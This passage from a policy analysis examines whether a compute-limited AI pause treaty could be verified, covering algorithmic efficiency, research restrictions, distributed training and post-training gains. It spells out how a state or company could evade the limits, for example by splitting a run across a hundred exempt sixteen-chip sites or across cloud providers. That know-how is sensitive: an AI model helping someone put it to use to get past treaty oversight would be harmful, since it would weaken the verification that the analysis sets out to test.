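At *r* = 3, a capability that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start is within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. The table gives the same calculation for a slower rate, which is close to Patel and Han's result, and a faster rate, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

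| Yearly fall in required compute | Equivalent limit after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

The MIRI draft's limit is meant to rule out training runs like the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the threefold rate, a laboratory could match that model within the limit after 15 months. At the tenfold rate, a run within the limit could be equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP after five years, which is about half a year's work for all the AI chips running at the end of 2025. I doubt that anyone should trust a tenfold rate for that long, but the lower rates would still undermine the limit.

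Finke expects the parties to relax an agreement by raising its compute limit in steps, each conditional on progress in safety. Rising algorithmic efficiency relaxes the agreement even if the parties never decide to raise the limit. If efficiency triples every year, keeping the limit fixed has the same effect as tripling it every year with unchanged methods.

The parties could lower the limit each year to compensate, but the limit would soon reach sizes that inspectors can't police. These are the limits that would hold capability constant for three years, with the time that the sixteen H100s exempt under the MIRI draft would need to reach them:

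| Yearly fall in required compute | Limit needed after 3 years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.4 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67 days |
| Tenfold | 10²¹ FLOP | 43 hours |

To keep the original five-year margin at the threefold rate, the parties would have to shrink the exemption to less than one H100 by the end of the third year.

The parties to a pause would also have to agree on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If they lowered the compute limit threefold a year and the true rate was tenfold, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If the true rate was twofold, they would be banning training runs whose resulting capabilities had been acceptable when they signed. AI companies know their own efficiency best, but they have commercial reasons to keep it secret and, under such a treaty, would have a reason to understate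 it.

### Whether the gains appear in smaller runs

All this assumes that a laboratory limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would make the same gains as one without a limit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

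The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, and swapped out one modern component at a time to measure how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Adding other inventions from the literature brought the total saving for small runs to less than 100-fold, well short of 22,000-fold.

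Much of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7, which together made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

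If future inventions follow the same pattern, laboratories under a low compute limit would benefit less from them. Some of the measured progress may also come from the growth of training runs, which a pause would stop.

Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP but extrapolated their conclusions up to 10²³ FLOP. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists about ten methods used in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Patel and Han found sizeable gains at only 10¹⁹ FLOP, mostly from data, which Gundlach and colleagues largely left out.

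Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains depend on scale but thinks this has little effect on current estimates. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between measurements. In his hypothetical example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with 2025 methods, a gain of about 3. To remove the effect of scale, the company could run the 2026 methods at the 2025 size of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the estimated gain falls only from about 3 to 2.5.

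Davidson's argument covers a developer whose compute stays constant. The MIRI draft would force the largest companies to work far below their present scale, where methods they developed for huge runs might help much less. But the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is ten times the level to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so laboratories would keep the large gains already made and lose only part of the new ones. A twofold yearly fall in the compute a capability needs seems a reasonable cautious guess under this limit. After three years, the same limit would then allow capabilities that had once needed eight times as much compute.

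### Research with a fixed number of chips

Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. If they ran short of compute for experiments, algorithmic efficiency might stop improving. It is not publicly known how much a lack of compute for experiments limits frontier research, and people who study automated research disagree about it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, they might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even without extra computing power. Forethought considers two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation takes time. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can run more of them.

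Davidson describes a ratio that many models of this process use:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

This *r* is different from the yearly factor used above. If *r* is greater than one, AI researchers improve AI fast enough for each round of progress to speed up the next. If it is less than one, ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and progress slows. Epoch AI says existing estimates fall on both sides of one. Scale-dependence would lower these estimates, because it means that growing training runs have inflated the measured efficiency gains.

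There is strong evidence that AI can do part of the work of improving algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Such work needs few chips, so a limit on large training runs would hardly affect it. Anthropic acknowledges that a shortage of compute or energy could still hold back progress, but thinks a stall is unlikely.

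It is less clear whether this help has sped up AI progress as a whole. IFP, an American think tank, found mixed evidence in August 2026. Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend, but Epoch AI's did not. METR later examined the question from inside Anthropic, but at the company's request its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

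The dispute over whether experiments are the bottleneck in algorithmic progress would matter more during a pause, because the existing models that data centres kept running could do research. If experiments are the bottleneck, inspectors could slow progress by restricting the chips used for them, however many models were doing research. If they aren't, models running on the chips left on for customers could do the research needed for further gains.

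### Restricting the research itself

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how inspectors could check the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. These would mainly cover research likely to make frontier models more capable. They might also cover the design of better AI chips and research that undermines verification, such as methods for training across scattered sites. Scher doesn't specify exactly which research should be restricted, although inspectors would need to know that before they could check anything.

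He lists 28 measures, some of them meant to prevent violations instead of detecting them. At a company that has declared itself, inspectors could:

- station auditors permanently on the premises, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978;
- have an AI read the company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so that no inspector sees trade secrets;
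- require researchers to register their plans for permitted work in advance;
- collect signed statements from at least five employees in different departments that no banned research is under way;
- test the company's models for gains in capability that nobody can explain.

Inspectors could look on declared chips for new methods in training code, banned improvements in training data, and customers who use an existing model to do forbidden research. To find secret projects, they would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants and whistleblowers. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

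Small experiments would be the hardest to find. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the inventions behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days. The MIRI draft exempts both clusters and runs of this size, so its compute rules would not cover these experiments. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

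Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the research when researchers tried to confirm an idea at scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the value of the best methods may be clear only in large tests. But a state could save up untested ideas and try them all when it broke the agreement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar warning from Anthropic that companies could use the waiting time under limits on pretraining to find better ways to train.

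The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. AI systems that do research would be harder to count, because anyone can copy them and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers. But constant surveillance of an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of a person.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If research fell to 10% and efficiency gains slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement would drop to about 1.12-fold, and the limit would take ten years to loosen as much as it otherwise would in one. But research rarely slows in proportion, because the best people may be among those who continue and large teams duplicate each other's work.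 If the pace varied with the square root of the effort, efficiency would still rise about 1.4-fold a year, or 2.8-fold over three years, compared with 27-fold without the slowdown. The parties might be able to accept that rate, but they would have trouble confirming it, because the gains they most needed to know about would be secret.

### A response window that shrinks

Even if research stopped completely, a pause could become harder to sustain as states built more chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader:

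follower's progress = its own research + a fixed share of the gap to the leader

When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes longer than its original lag. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries pause but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower could do research four times as fast after two years. If it then began to advance in secret, it would catch up with the frozen frontier in 5.74 months. Because the extra chips don't speed up copying, the time doesn't fall to a quarter of 12 months.

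This catch-up time sets the response window in the model. Gan counts the window from the start of the secret advance, so inspectors have to detect the advance and governments have to act before the window closes. As the window shrinks, deterring a violation takes more monitoring. At 6.89 months, that monitoring costs as much as a country gains from cooperating. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, and from then on the model no longer supports a voluntary agreement.

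| Change to the example | When cooperation fails |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides also do matched, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | From the start |

These dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario, whose figures are judgments. Gan also assumed values for the growth of compute, the benefits to each country and the cost of monitoring, and kept the leader's response window at 12 months. If that window shrank too, cooperation could fail sooner.

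A country with more chips can catch up faster under almost any reasonable assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. Better training methods would shorten the window further by getting more capability from each chip. A treaty could slow the process by limiting chip production as well as training runs. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, but in Gan's example even cheap monitoring supports cooperation for only about half that time.

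## Training spread across many sites

Better methods also allow distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, so a large run no longer needs a large building. Companies do this to get more electricity than one place can supply, and volunteers do it to pool chips that none of them could afford alone. A state could do it to break a treaty, by linking many small undeclared sites. Only this last use would directly undermine a pause, but the evidence on whether it would work comes from companies and volunteers, who publish what they do.

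*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "distributed" for training runs with one coordinator and calls community runs "decentralised", but other writers use the two words interchangeably.

### Why training usually needs fast connections

Most training runs stay in one data centre because their chips constantly exchange corrections, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. The exchanges happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, so the run's roughly 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

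Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, avoids most of the exchanges:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them, and a second program uses the average to update the shared model.
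5. Every site loads the updated model and starts again.

With H at 500, the sites exchange updates once for every 500 exchanges in ordinary training. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight groups of chips trained this way did as well as chips that exchanged updates at every step. For the model in Epoch AI's example, the same reduction would cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten.

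However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and the average of several good copies isn't always good. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill that separates the valleys.

Later versions compress the updates or send them in pieces while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program merges the changes from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a run divided into 16 groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for an undivided run. In separate experiments, models trained this way were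 about as good as conventionally trained ones. Google presumably wants this for reliability, but it also means that closing one site might not stop the run.

### Companies joining their own data centres

AI companies already train models across several buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data centres, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

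Epoch AI also worked out how a company could run a single training job on ten gigawatts, more than any one place in the United States could easily supply. Its plan used 23 sites beside existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The sites would exchange corrections at every step, as in ordinary training. Each step would take about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so training would be at most 5% slower than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

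Sites like these would be easy to find, because each would draw at least 300 megawatts, but they would make it harder to count the compute used in a training run. If two declared data centres trained one model together and each logged 6 × 10²³ FLOP, each would seem to be within the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, but the run would have exceeded it by 20%.

### Runs over the internet

Groups that train over the internet have much slower connections and usually much less money. Their largest completed run as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded their contributions. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with up to 20 active at a time. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold.

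| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not reported |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 82% |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but used the least compute by far. Its developers stopped the run after about two days because they wanted to test the training system, not to finish a model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training was about 65% as fast as it would have been on the same chips in one data centre. If a treaty ranked runs by parameter count alone, this test would rank above Covenant-72B, which used some 700 times as much compute.

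The last column measures only waiting, not whether each operation improved the model as much as it would have in one data centre. Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, against 66% for Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model that used nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models had different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. Consilience scored 24% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

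At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organizers could gather enough chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An investment as large as Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment might support 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Covenant-72B was a poor start to continued 20-fold growth, since it used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience.

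For a pause, how close an internet training run comes to the compute limit matters more than how close it comes to the frontier. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so an internet run twice as large would come close to it. Another open model, Marin 535B-A23B, has already passed the limit. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November. It uses 23 billion parameters for each token, so the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

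### A hundred small sites

Suppose a state has 100 sites with sixteen H100s each, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep without inspection. Together, the 1,600 chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second. At full efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, while one site alone would need five years.

Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that training a model across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training an equally good one at a single site. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, training takes about 2.5 times as much compute at 100 sites as at one, and about 6 times as much at 10,000.

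| Assumed loss | Compute needed to match a single-site run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 days |
| As measured with 8 sites | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 27 days |
| Extrapolated to 100 sites | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 45 days |
| Extrapolated to 10,000 sites | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 months |

These losses delay the finished model without delaying the violation, because the draft limits the number of operations regardless of how much each one contributes to training. The state would break the limit after 18 days plus any time the sites spent waiting for each other.

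A violator might be willing to wait far longer than any of these times. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a threefold improvement counts as 1.1. The idea is that when progress is fast, someone who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake a slow run. At current rates the formula gives about four and a half months. For a world under the MIRI draft, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending, which raises the result to about two years. A pause that slowed progress would therefore make slow, small violations more worthwhile, but it would also give inspectors longer to discover them.

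### A limit per site and a limit per run

A limit per site restricts how many chips may be kept together without inspection, and an inspector can check it in one visit. A limit per run restricts the total computing used to train one model, wherever it happens. The MIRI draft contains both, but complying with one doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. In the example, all 100 sites respect the sixteen-chip rule. Each does 10²² FLOP in the 18 days, which would barely be enough to require approval if it were a separate run. An inspector with one site's complete records would find almost nothing wrong.

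To enforce the limit on each training run, inspectors have to know which sites worked on the same model and add up the computation each site contributed. They could compare fingerprints of the models in the sites' logs, but sites exempt from inspection don't have to keep logs. For example, participants in the INTELLECT-1 run used eight H100s each. If they were at separate sites, the MIRI draft would have exempted each of them from inspection, even though the run as a whole would have needed the coalition's approval.

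A customer can also divide a training run among several cloud providers so that each one sees only a small job. Ansari calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Kryś and colleagues think it would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. The providers might be in different countries, so a treaty's verification body would need the right to combine records that no single government holds. The treaty would have to define a run by the model being trained, not by the building, owner or cloud account.

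### Whether verification becomes hopeless

The internet scholar Milton Mueller is the most sceptical. In Ansari's summary, Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and considers controlling all distributed computing unrealistic at best. Ansari doesn't go that far, but warns that frontier training could become harder to detect by physical means within a decade. Verification would be hopeless only if a violator had enough chips outside the inspectors' view, training stayed efficient across many sites, and nobody could notice the traffic, the purchases or the people involved.

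How many chips are enough depends mainly on the limit. The numbers below assume no loss of efficiency.

| Limit on a training run | Sites of 16 H100s that reach it in one year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 5,000 |

The sceptics have a strong case against the lowest limit, because the MIRI draft itself leaves sites of this size uninspected, but a much weaker case against the highest. Distributed training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number needed, as Kryś and colleagues emphasise, and the losses increase it. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. If new chips were registered, a secret network could use only older ones. But a 99% complete inventory at the end of 2025 would have missed 200,000 H100-equivalents, 125 times as many as the hundred sites need.

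The states could also lower the exemption. Halving it to eight H100s would double the number of sites a violator needed, but inspectors would have to visit many more laboratories and small businesses that had done nothing wrong. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) acknowledges this drawback.

Both sides tend to overstate how certain it is whether distributed training stays efficient at larger scales. Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes from a simulation that distributed training could exceed every compute threshold proposed or enacted so far, even with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number, and it assumes that the violator has all the high-quality data it needs. These are good reasons to doubt its predictions for frontier-scale runs, but they matter less near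 10²⁴ FLOP, where a violator needs few sites and could tolerate a sixfold loss of efficiency.

Rahman proposes an amendment to the MIRI draft that would increase these losses by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. In the usual form of DiLoCo, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. The draft counts only computing speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman estimates that under the amendment a violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. The rule would affect few ordinary users, since most workstations and single servers are well below the memory threshold.

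The sceptics are probably right about internet traffic. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns but accepts that competent violators might evade them, and Rahman does not recommend relying on this. Purchases and people are harder to hide. The hundred sites would contain about $50 million of chips, which somebody would have to buy, install and repair. If each site had an independent 1% chance of exposure during the run, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was exposed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One discovery could lead inspectors to the rest, although Rahman advises coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network, because the newest training methods keep working when a site drops out.

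That calculation flatters the inspectors when the violator is a state, which can vet its staff and put the sites on military bases. Rahman's own ratings reflect the difference:

| Measure | Effectiveness against private violators | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
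| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

No measure rates "high" against a state. Rahman argues that the measures together would make secret networks detectable again, which seems plausible for networks of hundreds of sites but optimistic for networks of five. Short-notice inspections depend on the other measures. Rahman cites the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, inspectors could follow up tips but not search a whole country for rooms containing sixteen chips.

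The research restrictions that Scher examines could extend to distributed training methods, and Barnett would include them. A ban could not undo the publication of existing methods such as DiLoCo, which has been in print since 2023. Companies also have good commercial reasons to develop such methods, such as saving on power connections and surviving hardware failures. A ban could do more to hinder work on keeping a training run efficient across hundreds of sites, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. Convincing tests of that would need many chips, which would make them easier to notice.

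## Capability gained after pretraining

A state that can't hide a pretraining run may be able to improve an existing model instead. Developers can make a model far more capable by training it a little further, giving it tools or letting it run for longer. Many of these improvements take so little compute that a limit on large training runs hardly affects them. Along with better training methods, they are the main reason to doubt the premise that capability doesn't rise much without large training runs.

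### Six routes to a better model

Three of the routes change the model's weights: reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the model on a small set of chosen examples, such as well-written code. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one.

The other three methods leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can connect it to tools such as a search engine and write software that feeds it a task in steps. They can let it reason longer before it answers, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. They can also run many copies as a team of agents, each working on part of a task with little human direction.

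| Route | Changes the weights? | Compute used | Inspection most likely to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | From about 1% of pretraining compute to more than 100% | Memory checks, re-running logged work |
| Fine-tuning on special data | Yes | Usually under 1% | Comparing the weights with an approved copy |
| Distillation | Yes, those of the model that learns | A few per cent, plus the stronger model's inference | Comparing the weights, sampling the text that leaves a site |
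| Tools and surrounding software | Usually not | Almost none | Reading the code, interviewing staff |
| Longer running time | No | Up to hundreds of times more per answer | Usage records |
| Teams of agents | No | The sum of what the agents use | Usage and customer records |

Distillation can take very little compute. Suppose a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token writes a billion tokens of worked solutions. At two FLOP per parameter, that takes 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 4.2 × 10²⁰. The total is about a twentieth of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, below which nobody has to ask permission.

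It is also unclear whether the stronger model's own training should count towards the total for the model that learns from it. If it isn't counted, the second model's logged FLOP will understate the compute used to produce it. DeepSeek-V3 is an example, since DeepSeek partly distilled it from an earlier version of R1.

### Measuring the gains in compute

Researchers compare these improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve the model by the same amount:

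compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to pretrain the model. C′ is the pretraining compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved one. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP learns to use a calculator and matches a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that has no calculator, the gain, C′/C, is 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure for this purpose and applied it to the techniques of the time. Most had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

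| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
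| Agents that share out subtasks and learn from mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds taken from other people's results. The gains are also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of that skill, but none on many other language tests.

Reasoning models brought a broader gain. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared several of them with the ordinary models they were probably based on and found a gain of around tenfold, with estimates from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The extra training probably added less than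 20% to the compute. Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's models that the reasoning training and the longer running time contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of about three.

A gain of 10 makes a model trained at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁵, at least on the tasks where the gain applies. Better pretraining would multiply this gain. If pretraining improves 1.9-fold a year, as Patel and Han's results imply, a model trained at the limit three years from now, with the same gain of 10, would match one trained today with about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no reasoning training.

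But current frontier models, including DeepSeek-R1, already have the reasoning gain, so it wouldn't push a model trained under the limit past them. The danger to a pause would be another method that brings an equally large gain. Scher and colleagues worry that a major innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning could arrive with little warning.

### How reinforcement learning grew

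DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its base model V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3 itself. The $294,000 paid for about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, and Epoch AI assumes that it runs them at 5–20% of their rated speed. On that assumption, training R1 from V3 took between about 3 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

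The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which MIRI kept in a summary published in May 2026. Training R1 from V3 would probably have fallen within that limit, although the coalition would have had to approve it.

Companies soon used much more compute for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. It mentions an estimate that post-training compute could then grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a July 2025 chart in which xAI suggested that it had used as much compute for post-training Grok 4 as for pretraining it.

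GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the series. To illustrate why, Epoch AI supposes that with older methods OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Newer methods could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. An inspector who used training FLOP to rank the two models by capability would probably have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expected the next model to use more compute, so total FLOP is probably still a rough guide to capability over several generations.

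The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may have had a newer base. If SemiAnalysis is right, a ban on new pretraining would barely have slowed OpenAI during those 18 months.

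### Whether the gains level off

Ord thinks the gains that reinforcement learning can deliver with little compute are nearly exhausted. He cites curves that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On a mathematics competition test, letting o1 run with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate the curves show, the same improvement through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more training compute.

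He estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take 100 times more pretraining compute. By November 2025, companies had managed roughly one such increase while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. A second increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

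Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that these data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Both points seem fair, but efficiency would have to improve enormously to make a second millionfold increase affordable.

A related argument is that reinforcement learning can't teach a model much beyond what it learned in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), using small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. Practice steadily raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt. But for the larger models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, so practice had mostly made them more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. Models with more pretraining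 also gained more from the same amount of practice.

Two studies of mathematical reasoning partly agree about what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it selected and refined reasoning patterns from pretraining but created no new ones. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, a modest but real gain in reasoning.

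There is also evidence on the other side. On the hardest chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues saw correct moves emerge that had been nearly absent, though practice also reinforced some wrong ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a far larger model, trained for programming, whose average score and best score over several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor sells the model, but it measured these scores on tasks held back from training, and its work is much closer to frontier practice than chess puzzles are.

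Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, that can matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task without error in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82% of attempts. The levelling-off argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about how far a fixed base model can go, but not very reassuring about how useful it could become over a few years of a pause.

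### A frozen model run as a team

Even if a pause stops all changes to a model's weights, its owners can still run more copies of it and organise them better. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) says that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. If there were 40 agents, a single agent working at the same speed would have needed more than 14 months and would have had to keep track of the whole project.

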